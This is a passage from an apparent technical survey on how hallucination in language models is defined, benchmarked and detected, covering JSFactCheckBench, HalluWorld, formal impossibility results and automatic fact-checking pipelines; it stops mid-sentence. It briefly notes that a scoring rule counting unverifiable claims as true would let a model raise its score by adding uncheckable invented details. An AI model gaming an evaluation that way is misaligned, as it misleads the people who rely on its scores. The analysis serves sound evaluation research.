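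The restrictions on pages also affect the 29.2% of claims labeled "not enough information". The search left out PDF files, and annotators could not use pages that required a login or payment. They had about nine pages per claim on average, and only two claims had none, so the label almost always means that the available pages did not settle the claim. A PDF report or a specialist book might still settle some of these claims, so the label does not mean that a claim is unverifiable.

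Annotators followed a special rule for negative claims, such as the claim that the Japan Meteorological Agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024. Agencies rarely state what they have not announced, so a page confirming this claim is unlikely to exist. If none of the pages mentioned such an announcement, annotators marked the claim as supported, without a link.

This is reasonable when the event would have left traces that a search should find. But if an answer had said that the agency *had* made the announcement, the same pages would presumably have led to "not enough information". The benchmark can therefore treat a claim as unsettled and its denial as supported on the same evidence.

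### Vague words

Some claims are too vague to check against evidence. The annotation guidelines for JSFactCheckBench give the example "The Japanese government allocates a large budget to scholarship programs for international students." They class it as unevaluable because it gives no standard for "large". If the answer adds that the budget is 22.2 billion yen, annotators can judge the claim because they can check the figure against a source, even though "large" is still undefined.

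The guidelines list three other kinds of claim that cannot be evaluated. These are value judgements, such as "The government should be more transparent"; hypothetical statements, such as "If such an incident really did occur, the truth will come to light"; and a model's remarks about itself, such as a statement that it cannot provide details about specific individuals.

People disagree about when a word is too vague, as the dispute over "superior" silver nanoparticle coatings showed. JSFactCheckBench resolves such disagreements in favor of checking. If two annotators consider "large" too vague and the third finds a page that seems to support the claim, the claim counts as supported. The 9.1% share of unevaluable claims is therefore probably lower than it would be under a majority vote.

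Some claims use precise words, but whether they are true depends on who is speaking or where. Liu and Roth give the example of asking which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorized first, where the answer depends on the country. They also cite research in which more than half of a set of naturally occurring questions were ambiguous. An answer can be right for one reading of a question and wrong for another, so a checker has to choose a reading before looking for evidence.

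### Disputed matters and conflicting sources

Even reliable sources can disagree about a precise claim. If one is out of date, specifying a reference time usually resolves the disagreement. If one contains an error, the checker has to decide which source is more trustworthy.

Other disagreements involve no mistake that a checker could find. Liu and Roth distinguish factual conflicts from conflicts of opinion, such as whether animals should have legal rights. The claim that Rome fell because it lost the African provinces doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it is about what happened, but historians who know the same evidence disagree about it. A reference that takes one side would penalize essays that take the other, as would a one-sided list of expected content. It is safer to test how the essay describes the debate, since the claim that many historians hold a view is easier to verify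 than the view itself.

JSFactCheckBench cannot show how often its approved sources conflict. Annotators read the pages in a fixed order and stopped when they could make a judgement. If the second page supported a claim and the seventh contradicted it, they would normally have stopped before reaching the seventh. When annotators did reach opposite verdicts, a majority vote produced a single label, and the benchmark has no label for "disputed", so the data don't record the disagreement. This would matter a lot for an essay about causes, though probably little for the price of an ambulance.

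Automatic checkers may handle such conflicts badly. Liu and Roth cite a study in which language models chose between real documents on controversial questions. The models mostly preferred the documents most relevant to the question, and often ignored whether a text cited scientific references or had a neutral tone. Liu and Roth also cite studies in which even a small amount of misinformation among the retrieved pages made answers much less accurate. Researchers have responded by training models to decline to answer when the evidence conflicts, or to clarify an ambiguous question before answering.

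### Six models on main and supplementary claims

Niwa and colleagues asked six language models to label the 1,738 claims that annotators had judged evaluable. Four were open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion weights, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In the comparison below, each model received the text of the page containing the deciding passage. The bottom row shows the score from labeling every claim as supported, calculated from the label counts.

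| Model | Main claims | Supplementary claims | All claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.0% | 77.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0% | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 69.7% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 64.8% | 72.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 56.3% | 68.7% | 64.8% |
| Always "supported" | 54.3% | 54.7% | 53.5% |

Every model did worse on main claims, which answer the question, than on supplementary claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for Sonnet 5, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Llama-3.1-Swallow. The mix of labels is almost the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference. The reason may be that main claims tend to deal with the rumor itself, while supplementary claims more often give background that is consistent across many pages.

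There are about 2.5 times as many supplementary claims as main ones, so the overall score mostly reflects the less important material. Sonnet 5 has the highest overall score, but it scores lower than three other models on main claims, and the difference from GPT-5.1 is significant. Similarly, if an essay's score gives every claim the same weight, the essay could get the cause of Rome's fall wrong and still score well by getting twenty dates right.

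Niwa and colleagues also varied how much information they gave the models. They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Random guessing would give 0.31.

| What the model receives with the claim | Macro-F1, lowest to highest |
| --- | --- |
| No evidence | 0.44 to 0.60 |
| The deciding passage | 0.69 to 0.77 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages, including the deciding passage | 0.46 to 0.71 |

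The four open models were less accurate when they had to choose between pages than when they received only the right page, but GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 did about equally well in both cases. A test that supplies the deciding passage would make all six models look similar, although finding that passage is a large part of fact checking.

Stating the reference time changed the scores by at most 0.063, sometimes for the worse, and the effect was significant for only three of the models. Adding the original question and the full answer did more harm. With the deciding passage supplied, this addition raised the share of claims that LLM-jp-4 called supported from 54% to 93%, although the model was instructed not to treat the answer as evidence. All four open models shifted towards "supported", while the two commercial models changed much less. This is a problem for checking essays, because a checker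 often needs the surrounding text to understand a claim.

### One unverifiable sentence under five rules

Suppose the Roman essay also includes the sentence "Romulus Augustulus ate figs on the morning Odoacer deposed him." The sentence is true or false, like the claim that Dulce sang to the young Afonso, but probably no surviving record shows which. Researchers disagree about what to call such a sentence.

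One recent rule comes from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which tested inexpensive models that return a verdict and a probability instead of text. The table compares this rule with four others.

| Rule | Label for the sentence about figs | Does it count as an error? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | fact-conflicting | yes |
| Liu and colleagues | unknown | no |
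| Niwa and colleagues | not enough information | no, it has its own label |
| Atmakuru and Goyal, web checker | true | no |
| Liu, Xue and colleagues | factual fabrication | yes, but separately from contradictions |

Zhang and colleagues chose a wide definition for ease of use. It counts unverifiable statements as fact-conflicting, so an annotator who can't verify a sentence doesn't have to decide whether it is plausible or harmless. Zhang and colleagues concede that many people would exempt unverifiable statements that fit common sense, such as an idea for a research paper, but they make no such exception. They say instead that hallucinations are not always harmful, and that an idea for a paper may draw on widely accepted understanding even though nobody can check it directly. This keeps the definition consistent, but "fact-conflicting" then includes useful suggestions that conflict with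 no fact.

Liu and colleagues use the word hallucination only for errors that reflect incorrect beliefs about the reference world. For an open question, they take real-world facts as the reference. The emperor either ate figs or did not, so "unknown" describes only the evidence. While the truth of a claim is unknown, nobody has shown that the belief behind it is incorrect.

Niwa and colleagues base the label on the pages that the annotators had. Their guidelines give as examples Ohtani's supposed birth time and a claim that, according to insiders, there was a secret agreement. Someone may still find a record of the birth time, but the evidence about the figs is probably lost. Both claims get the same label because annotators can report that they found no evidence, but can rarely prove that nobody could find any.

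Atmakuru and Goyal needed statements that were definitely false for their experiment on memorized falsehoods, because true ones would have weakened it. For trivia questions, they told their web checker to mark a claim as true if it was partly true, extremely vague or impossible to verify. One of them later checked 200 of the statements the checker had marked false and found that 98% were false. This check doesn't show how many false statements the checker had marked as true.

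For questions about stories, the same paper uses almost the opposite rule and counts a fact as hallucinated if the story does not support it. If the question were about a novel that features Romulus but never mentions figs, the sentence would be a hallucination. The difference makes sense because the novel contains everything the question is about, whereas the web doesn't contain everything that happened in 476.

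Liu, Xue and colleagues follow Huang and colleagues in treating contradiction and fabrication as separate types. They reason that different errors require different evidence, so a judge could be good at finding one and poor at the other. Their results only partly support this. On one dataset, all six judges scored 12 to 18 percentage points higher on fabrications than on contradictions, but on another there was no consistent gap. GPT-4o had inserted the errors in the first dataset, so the fabrications there may have been easy to spot. The judges also received no web pages for these two types, so they had to decide from their own knowledge whether a claim was unverifiable.

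The choice of rule can change a model's error rate more than most improvements to the model would. Of the 1,738 evaluable claims in JSFactCheckBench, 250 were refuted and 559 lacked enough information. The same labels give three very different results:

| Treatment of the 559 unsettled claims | Calculation | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as true | 250 / 1,738 | 14.4% |
| Leave them out | 250 / 1,179 | 21.2% |
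| Count them as errors | 809 / 1,738 | 46.5% |

There is a good argument for counting unverifiable claims as errors. A model that writes about the emperor's figs has no more evidence than the reader does, so it has made the detail up, even if it happens to be right. If such claims counted as true, a model could improve its score by adding details that nobody can check.

The argument against this rule is that the error rate would depend on how thoroughly the checker searched. Allowing PDF files as evidence might lower the 46.5% even if the answers stayed the same. The rule would also penalize a model for true claims that the approved pages do not mention.

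Reporting separate counts of refuted and unsettled claims therefore seems better, because readers can calculate any of the three rates from those counts but cannot recover the counts from a single combined rate.

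## Formal definitions and the truth function they assume

Each rule for unverifiable sentences, such as the one about the emperor's figs, takes a claim and returns a label. In their unified definition of hallucination, Liu and colleagues formalize such a rule as a *truth function*. Other researchers' proofs about whether models must hallucinate, and whether software can detect it, also assume some way to separate correct output from incorrect. A program can do this for many questions about a chess position, but nobody has a rule that covers everything an essay on the fall of Rome might claim.

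### The definition, symbol by symbol

The definition starts with a *reference world*, $W = (S, H, R)$. $S$ is the set of states the world could be in. $H$ is the set of possible interaction histories, which can include instructions, earlier dialogue and logs. $R$ is the set of rules for which combinations of state and history can occur. A document, a database, a simulator or a program can serve as $W$.

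For a given input $x$, Liu and colleagues add three more components:

- The *view function* $V(W, x)$ selects the part of the world that is relevant to the input. In most of the paper it stands for what the model can see.
- The *conflict policy* $P$ settles which source wins when sources disagree, for example that a database overrides the prompt.
- The *truth function* $T_{W,P}(x, c)$ assigns "true", "false" or "unknown" to each atomic claim $c$.

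If $C(y)$ is the set of atomic claims in an output $y$, then

$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}.$$

One false claim is enough to make an output fact-conflicting, and claims labelled "unknown" don't count as false. Hedged claims mostly fall outside the framework. For example, "X is likely true" has no verdict, though "X is 70% likely" can have one.

The last line does not include $V$, so a model can hallucinate about something outside its view. Liu and colleagues use this to explain the benefit of retrieval, which improves the model's view without changing the facts.

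The formula also has no term for what the model has learned, so it can't distinguish an incorrect picture of the world from an error caused by training that rewarded confident answers. Liu and colleagues want to call only the first of these hallucination.

### Changing the conflict policy

Whether the model hallucinated when it called Sherlock Holmes fictional, although its passage gave his address, depends on $P$. If the passage overrides outside facts, the claim that Holmes has no real address is false and the reply is a hallucination, but if outside facts override the passage, the claim is true. Liu and colleagues use the example only as an opening illustration and do not specify the components.

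In their second example, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and provides no supporting text. The model answers that Haruki Murakami won it for his novels about alienation and surrealism. Jon Fosse won, so the claim is false under the policy that real-world facts override the model's memory. If the user had pasted a mistaken news item naming Murakami and asked who won according to that item, a policy that gives the item priority would make the same claim true.

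The model's answer also gives a reason for the award. Liu and colleagues turn this into the claim that Murakami writes novels about alienation and surrealism, and mark it true. Their version leaves out the word "for", which linked the novels to the award, just as the careless split of the sentence about Rome's African provinces left out "because".

In the third example, which involves retrieval, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. According to the retrieved page, Freedonia is a fictional country in the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. Retrieved pages override everything else, so both claims about Freedstadt are false.

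If the prompt overrode the page instead, Freedonia would be a real place whose capital the prompt does not name. The claims about its capital, "Freedstadt", and its population would both be unknown. The answer would then contain no false claims, so it would not be a hallucination even though the model made up all of it.

| Claim | Policy | Verdict | Other policy | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
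| Holmes has no real address. | The passage overrides outside facts. | false | Outside facts override the passage. | true |
| Murakami won the 2023 prize. | Real-world facts override the model's memory. | false | A mistaken news item overrides real-world facts. | true |
| The capital of Freedonia is Freedstadt. | The retrieved page overrides the prompt. | false | The prompt overrides the retrieved page. | unknown |

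Even a stated policy does not determine every verdict. Under their own policy, Liu and colleagues label the claim about Freedonia's population "unknown" because the film does not give a population, but they label the claim about its capital "false" because Freedonia does not exist. They use the film as the reference world for the first claim and the real world for the second. Another evaluator with the same $W$ and $P$ could reasonably have called the population claim false as well.

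The Nobel Prize is an unusually easy case among open questions because the Swedish Academy's decision makes someone the winner, so the official record can hardly be wrong. There is no such official decision to settle why the Western Roman Empire fell.

### Chess and the HalluWorld benchmark

In chess, the state is the position of the pieces and the history is the list of moves so far. Suppose a model claims that White can capture Black's queen in one move, but a pawn is in the way. A program that encodes the rules of chess can list every legal move, find that none captures the queen, and return "false" without an annotator or encyclopedia. An evaluator can also change the model's view without changing the position, for instance by showing it the board, the list of moves, or both.

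This works for claims about legal moves, captures and checks. Liu and colleagues also suggest asking for White's best move and the reasons for it, which is much harder to score. Chess is finite, so every position has a correct evaluation in principle, but no computer can search a typical middlegame to the end. So even in chess, an exact and practical $T$ covers only some claims about a game.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on the definition. It has 839 questions about small grid worlds with rooms, doors, fire and floods, 350 about chess positions, and 529 about the text record of an AI agent working on a Linux computer. The questions have short answers in a fixed format, so nobody has to extract claims. The simulator or a chess engine supplies the correct answers to the grid-world and chess questions.

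The terminal questions depend more on a language model, because GPT-5.4 wrote them from records of changes to the file system and rated whether each had an unambiguous answer. The benchmark includes only the questions with the top rating. A fixed program scored the models' answers.

The table gives the share of wrong answers for six models. The last two columns cover the questions that test whether a model admits it lacks enough information. The chess set has no questions of this kind.

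| Model | Grid | Chess | Terminal | Uncertainty: grid | Uncertainty: terminal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 23.1% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 0.3% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% | 3.4% | 39.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7% | 19.8% | 17.8% | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% | 1.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% | 0.5% | 47.1% |

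The first four models wrote out long reasoning before answering, with a budget of about 16,000 tokens, while the other two had only 256 tokens for an answer. Liu and colleagues therefore caution against attributing the gap between the two groups to ability alone.

Some chess questions included a second description of the position, a line of standard notation with two pieces swapped. This raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0% and o3's from 2.0% to 6.0%. An answer based on the corrupted line is wrong only because the policy gives the board priority over that line.

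The uncertainty questions don't quite fit the definition. Suppose a model guesses that the door in a room it has not seen is red, and the simulator does have a red door there. $T$ returns "true", so the guess is not a hallucination under the formula. But the benchmark counts a definite answer as a hallucination when the correct response is "can't determine". Whether that is the correct response depends on what the model could see, which the formula does not include.

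### Inevitable hallucination with a computable truth

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, represent the truth as a function $f$. For every input string $s$, $f(s)$ is the only correct output. A model $h$ passes through the states $h^{[0]}, h^{[1]}, \ldots$ as it trains on more and more examples of $f$. It hallucinates with respect to $f$ if every one of these states gives a wrong output for at least one input:

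$$\forall i \; \exists s : h^{[i]}(s) \neq f(s).$$

The proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. It takes any set of models that a program can list and puts all their training states in one sequence, $\hat h_0, \hat h_1, \hat h_2, \ldots$, and all possible inputs in another, $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$. It then defines $f(s_0)$ as some string other than $\hat h_0(s_0)$, $f(s_1)$ as some string other than $\hat h_1(s_1)$, and so on, so every state is wrong about at least one input. If $f(s_i)$ differs from what every state up to $\hat h_i$ outputs for $s_i$, each state is wrong about infinitely many inputs. The set can contain just one model, so for every computable model there is some $f$ on which it fails in all its training states.

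The theorem assumes that the model always produces an output, that each input has exactly one correct output, and that the model learns about $f$ only from examples. The theorem holds even if the model has unlimited time and data. Xu and colleagues note that the result for single models does not apply if a search engine or database supplies other information about $f$.

The conclusion is weaker than the title suggests, because the proof constructs $f$ from the models' own outputs so that it disagrees with them. A pocket calculator that answers 11 to "3 + 8" hallucinates with respect to a computable function that gives 12 for this input. This isn't a defect in the calculator, because that function isn't addition. Applying the theorem to errors about Rome would require a separate argument that the facts about Rome resemble the function in the proof.

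Xu and colleagues do give examples in which $f$ is something people might want. One is to list all strings of length $n$ made from two characters. There are $2^n$ of them, so a model whose running time grows only as a power of $n$ must fail once $n$ is large enough. This limit is real, but the model fails because it lacks time, which has little to do with inventing the date of a battle.

The assumption of a single correct output does not suit essays. If $f$ gave one essay for the prompt about Rome, every other essay would be a hallucination, even if it contained only true sentences. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replaces the single output with a set of acceptable ones, $F_0(s)$, and proves that for some choice of these sets every model fails on infinitely many inputs. A prompt can now have more than one acceptable essay, but the proof still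 chooses the sets to make models fail. Failures can also be infinite in number but very rare in practice. For example, a model that failed on every prompt longer than a million words, and on no others, would fail on infinitely many inputs, but people would almost never type one of them.

The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the work of Xu and colleagues that developers should try to reduce and manage hallucination rather than eliminate it. That may be good advice, but their theorem supports it only for a model that people expect to compute any function at all.

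### A fixed set of valid outputs

Kalai and colleagues argue that not every system must make errors. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Their own theorem concerns *base models*, which have completed only the first stage of training, where they learn to predict text.

It assumes a finite set of plausible strings, divided in advance into valid strings $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. With prompts included, each prompt $c$ has its own valid responses $\mathcal{V}_c$ and errors $\mathcal{E}_c$. The training text contains no errors. The lower bound on the rate of generated errors, roughly twice the classification error, is in full

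$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} \;-\; \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate from using the model's probabilities to classify responses as valid or invalid, on an equal mix of valid responses and random errors. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability under the model and under the training text of the responses to which the model assigns relatively high probability. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ should be small after the first stage of training, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

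A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. If the model misclassifies 10% of the mixed responses, its generation error rate is at least $20\% - 2/364 - \delta$, or about $19.5\% - \delta$.

The middle term makes the bound much less useful for open-ended writing. It is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. If the prompts include both an essay question with millions of valid answers and a yes-or-no question with a single wrong one, the fraction is in the millions and the lower bound is far below zero, so the theorem is still true but doesn't rule out any error rate.

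Kalai and colleagues extend the framework to biographies by counting a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, although they consider degrees of error more natural. They also exclude cases in which whether a response is an error depends on context outside the prompt and response, such as when a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. Both choices assume that every response already belongs to $\mathcal{V}$ or $\mathcal{E}$. If historians disagree about a response's central claim, someone has to assign the response to one of the two sets before the theorem applies.

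### Whether software can detect hallucination

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could learn to recognize a hallucinating model. They represent a possible world as the set of statements that are true in it. The detector is given a list of possible worlds that includes the actual world, $K$, but does not identify it. It receives the statements in $K$ one at a time, and can query whether the model produces a given statement. The model hallucinates if $G$, the set of everything it can produce, contains a statement outside $K$. The detector succeeds if, from some finite time on, its verdict on the model is always correct.

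Their first theorem is that such a detector exists for a list of worlds if and only if some method eventually identifies $K$ from its true statements. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown in the 1960s and 1980s that many lists have no such method.

A standard example in that field uses numbers as statements. The possible worlds are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the world in which every whole number is true. The model produces every number. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 again and again. This is consistent with the world {1}, in which the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually report a hallucination. The adversary then switches to 2 until the detector reports one again, then to 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the actual world is the one in which all numbers are true. The model never hallucinates in that world, yet the detector reports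 a hallucination infinitely many times.

Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each world consists of the multiples of some number, and state that no detector exists for it. This appears to be a mistake, though it does not affect the theorem. In the world of even numbers, 2 must eventually appear, and from then on the smallest number shown so far identifies the world. The same method works for the multiples of any other number.

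In their second theorem, the detector also sees false statements, and every possible statement eventually appears with a correct true-or-false label. A simple detector then exists for every list of worlds. It reports a hallucination once it finds that the model produces a statement labelled false.

The positive result depends on labels that already record whether a statement is true. Someone must know that "Odoacer deposed Romulus in 467" is false before labeling it, so the detector isn't needed to check that sentence. The detector also judges the model as a whole, and the theorem sets no limit on how long it may take to reach a correct verdict. Karbasi and colleagues acknowledge that some real statements may not be clearly accurate or inaccurate, and they see this as a reason to think detection is even harder in practice. That is fair for the negative result, but such statements also make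 the positive result less relevant.

The negative result doesn't show that fact checking fails either. To check the date of the deposition, for example, a fact checker can look it up without first having to learn which world is actual from an endless list of truths.

### Tarski and the definition of truth

One might suspect a deeper obstacle, that truth itself cannot be defined. The logician Alfred Tarski proved a theorem of roughly this form in *The Concept of Truth in Formalized Languages* (1933). He also gave a test that any definition of truth should pass. It should imply every sentence of the following form:

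> "Odoacer deposed Romulus in 476" is true if and only if Odoacer deposed Romulus in 476.

The left side mentions a sentence, and the right side uses it to describe the world. The schema applies in the same way to sentences about chess, chemistry or the reasons for Rome's fall. It explains what it means for the sentence to be true, but not how to find out whether Odoacer did it.

The undefinability theorem applies to formal languages that can express addition and multiplication of whole numbers. One can number the sentences of such a language, so that statements about numbers can also describe sentences. Suppose the language had a formula $\text{True}(n)$ that held exactly when $n$ was the number of a true sentence. By a standard construction, there is then a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to the statement that $L$ is not true:

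$$L \leftrightarrow \neg\,\text{True}(\ulcorner L \urcorner),$$

where $\ulcorner L \urcorner$ is the number of $L$. But Tarski's schema requires $L \leftrightarrow \text{True}(\ulcorner L \urcorner)$. The two together are a contradiction, so no such formula exists.

Adding the label "unknown" would not avoid the problem, because $T$ would still fail on the claim "$T$ does not label this claim true." If $T$ labels the claim true, it is false. If $T$ labels it false or unknown, it is true, but $T$ has not labeled it true. So no truth function can label every claim correctly when the claims include ones about its own labels.

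An essay on Rome doesn't make claims about the truth function used to check it. Tarski's theorem rules out defining truth for a whole language within that same language. It allows a definition in a richer language, and logicians routinely define truth for arithmetic within set theory. It also allows a rule for a limited set of sentences, such as those about legal chess moves.

Truth in a formal language can be definable and computable but still take too long to compute in practice. A program can decide every sentence of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, but in the worst case the time required grows doubly exponentially with the length of the sentence. For this reason, Xu and colleagues include it in their list of problems on which models will fail.

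A checker needs evidence that Odoacer deposed Romulus in 476, and can get it without a general definition of truth. Claims about the causes of Rome's fall are hard to check because the evidence is disputed and the words are vague, and both problems would remain if Tarski's theorem were false.

### Truth as a parameter

Each formal definition of hallucination requires a way to judge whether an output is correct, and each uses a different one.

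| Work | What separates correct from incorrect | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | the truth function $T_{W,P}$ | whoever designs the evaluation |
| Xu and colleagues | the function $f$ | the proof constructs it |
| Kalai and colleagues | the sets $\mathcal{V}$ and $\mathcal{E}$ | an assumption |
| Karbasi and colleagues | the set $K$ | an adversary chooses it |

One could argue from this that such definitions are only schemas of the form "an output hallucinates if it contains a claim that is false according to ___", where the evaluator fills in the blank. To apply the schema to open-ended text, the evaluator would need a truth function for anything the text might claim. Nobody can write one, because no reference covers every claim, many claims are vague, and experts disagree about others. The evaluator therefore can't use the schema to judge an essay until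 someone has decided by other means how to treat such claims.

Much of this is right, and some of the researchers agree with parts of it. Xu and colleagues chose a formal world to avoid "the difficult problem of formalizing 'correctness' in our real world". In the June 2026 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues concede that open-domain questions have no single complete reference world. They recommend using a limited reference with a fixed version, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a given day, and accept that an evaluation then measures consistency with that reference instead of absolute truth.

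The definition also places almost no restriction on $T$. A function that returned "unknown" for every claim would qualify, and no output would then count as a hallucination. Two research groups could follow the definition exactly and report very different rates for the same essays. The rate for the Japanese claims, for example, was 14.4% or 46.5% depending on how unsettled claims were treated.

But a definition can leave a blank and still be sound. For example, a library book is overdue if its reader still has it after the due date. This definition is correct even though it contains no due dates, and a librarian can see from it what to look up. Liu and colleagues argue similarly that their definition makes evaluators state choices they would otherwise make silently. An evaluator who has to write down a policy for the Holmes question will at least notice that it has two possible answers.

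The argument also requires more than a checker needs. The essay is written before it is checked, so the checker needs verdicts only on the claims in that essay, not on every possible claim. Annotators reached verdicts on most of the claims in the Japanese benchmark. For the deposition of Romulus, filling the schema's blank with "the historical facts" gives a clear verdict, although nobody could list all the historical facts.

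So the argument holds in a narrower form. Nobody can specify the whole truth function for open-ended text, but people can often determine its value for a particular claim. When they can't, as with the claim that Rome fell because it lost the African provinces, the formalism doesn't help them decide, because it includes the label "unknown" but no rule for how much historians must disagree before the label applies.

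### Ways to avoid the missing truth function

Some researchers see hallucination mainly as a calibration problem, in which a model answers when it should express doubt. Defining hallucination as a mismatch between confidence and knowledge might make the truth function unnecessary. Liu and colleagues reply with the example of an agent whose picture of a web page lacks the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it reports that it is unsure how to proceed. It has said nothing false, but the task still fails because the picture is incomplete.

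That reply shows that calibration isn't enough for a useful agent, but a more direct problem is that most forms of calibration depend on truth. Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model whose answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected score is

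$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. This is a sensible incentive, but the grader has to know which answers are mistakes. The same applies to Kim and colleagues' definition of hallucination as a confident incorrect response.

The quantity $\delta$ is an exception because an auditor can estimate it without judging whether any text is true, by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to training text and to its own output. But a model that gave every plausible string the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero and still produce errors most of the time. In Kalai and colleagues' theorem, a small $\delta$ is part of the reason that base models make errors, so it can't be used to define the absence of errors.

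Another option is to use a corpus in place of the world, as HalluLens does with Wikipedia and as Liu and colleagues now recommend for open questions. This makes results reproducible, because two groups with the same copy can check the same claims. However, errors in the corpus then count as true, and the evaluator still has to decide how to treat claims that the corpus doesn't address. Liu and colleagues' news summary example includes a rule that the article is a complete description of the events. Under the same rule for Wikipedia, a true detail from a specialist book could count as false because no article mentions it. Without the rule, both that detail and an invented one would be classed as unknown.

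One could also test models only in synthetic worlds, where the truth function is exact. An evaluator can then change one thing and keep the rest fixed, which is impossible with essays. In one HalluWorld level, Claude Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers 28.4% of the time without a notice board explaining the rules and 42.0% of the time with an accurate one. Liu and colleagues suggest that written rules, even correct ones, can disrupt a model's reasoning about causes.

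It is hard to generalize from HalluWorld to other kinds of text, since error rates differ widely even between its own settings. Kimi K2.6 got 9.3% of the grid questions wrong and 56.5% of the terminal questions. GPT-5.5 almost always admitted uncertainty when it should have in the grid worlds, but failed to do so on nearly a quarter of such questions about the terminal. If a low error rate in a grid world does not predict the rate in a Linux terminal, it is weak evidence about a history essay, where some claims have no agreed answer to score against.

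## Automatic fact checking against references

Developers who want to compare several versions of a model on thousands of essays can't afford human checking at the Japanese benchmark's price. They instead use programs that now rely mostly on language models.

### The four steps

A checker for long text usually works in four steps:

1. *Extract claims.* A language model turns the text into a list of separate claims.
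2. *Find evidence.* The program searches the web, an encyclopedia or a fixed collection of documents for passages about each claim.
3. *Judge each claim.* A language model, or a smaller classifier trained to recognize entailment, decides whether the passages support the claim.
4. *Combine the verdicts.* The program calculates a score, usually the share of claims that the evidence supports.

If an answer about Odoacer makes ten claims and eight are true, a perfect checker would give it a score of 80%. The table shows how one kind of mistake at each step would change that score.

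| Step | Mistake | Reported score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | The model changes the wrong year, 467, to 476 while copying the claim. | 9/10 = 90% |
| Evidence | The search finds no page about one of the true claims, which then counts as unsupported. | 7/10 = 70% |
| Judging | A page says that Odoacer deposed Romulus but gives no year, and the judge accepts the claim with the year 467. | 9/10 = 90% |
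| Combination | The answer repeats two true claims in other words, and the program counts them again. | 10/12 = 83% |

A checker's mistakes can cancel out in its overall score. If eight of ten claims are true, but the search finds no evidence for one true claim and the judge accepts one false claim, the checker still reports 80%, even though two of its verdicts are wrong. That score may be good enough for a developer who only needs an average, but the wrong verdicts mislead a reader who wants to know which sentences to distrust.

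Mistakes also blur the difference between models. If a checker accepts a share $a$ of the true claims and a share $b$ of the false ones, then a model whose claims are true with frequency $P$ has an expected score of

$$aP + b(1-P).$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74% and one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to six. The order can reverse if the better model writes about obscure people. The search finds fewer pages about them, so $a$ might be 0.7 for that model's claims, and its score would drop to 65%.

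### From FActScore to VeriScore

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) outlines how the first two steps developed. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) extracts atomic facts with a method specific to biographies. SAFE (2024) also works on other subjects. It extracts the claims, rewrites those with vague references, and then drops those irrelevant to the question.

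Song and colleagues objected that this relevance check also removed many verifiable claims. Their method, VeriScore (2024), which is still in use, extracts only verifiable claims and uses the neighbouring sentences as context, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Its lack of a relevance check turns out to matter, because it credits any supported claim, even one unrelated to the question.

### Two criteria for short answers

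Short factual questions usually come with a stored answer, so a checker can judge a response without first searching for evidence. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, a University of Helsinki study by Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), used such questions to test whether automatic judges apply the criterion that researchers intend.

Let $R$ be the stored reference answers and $C$ the set of claims in a model's answer. The notation $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that it contradicts the claim. Each criterion has the value 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. In slightly simplified notation, they are

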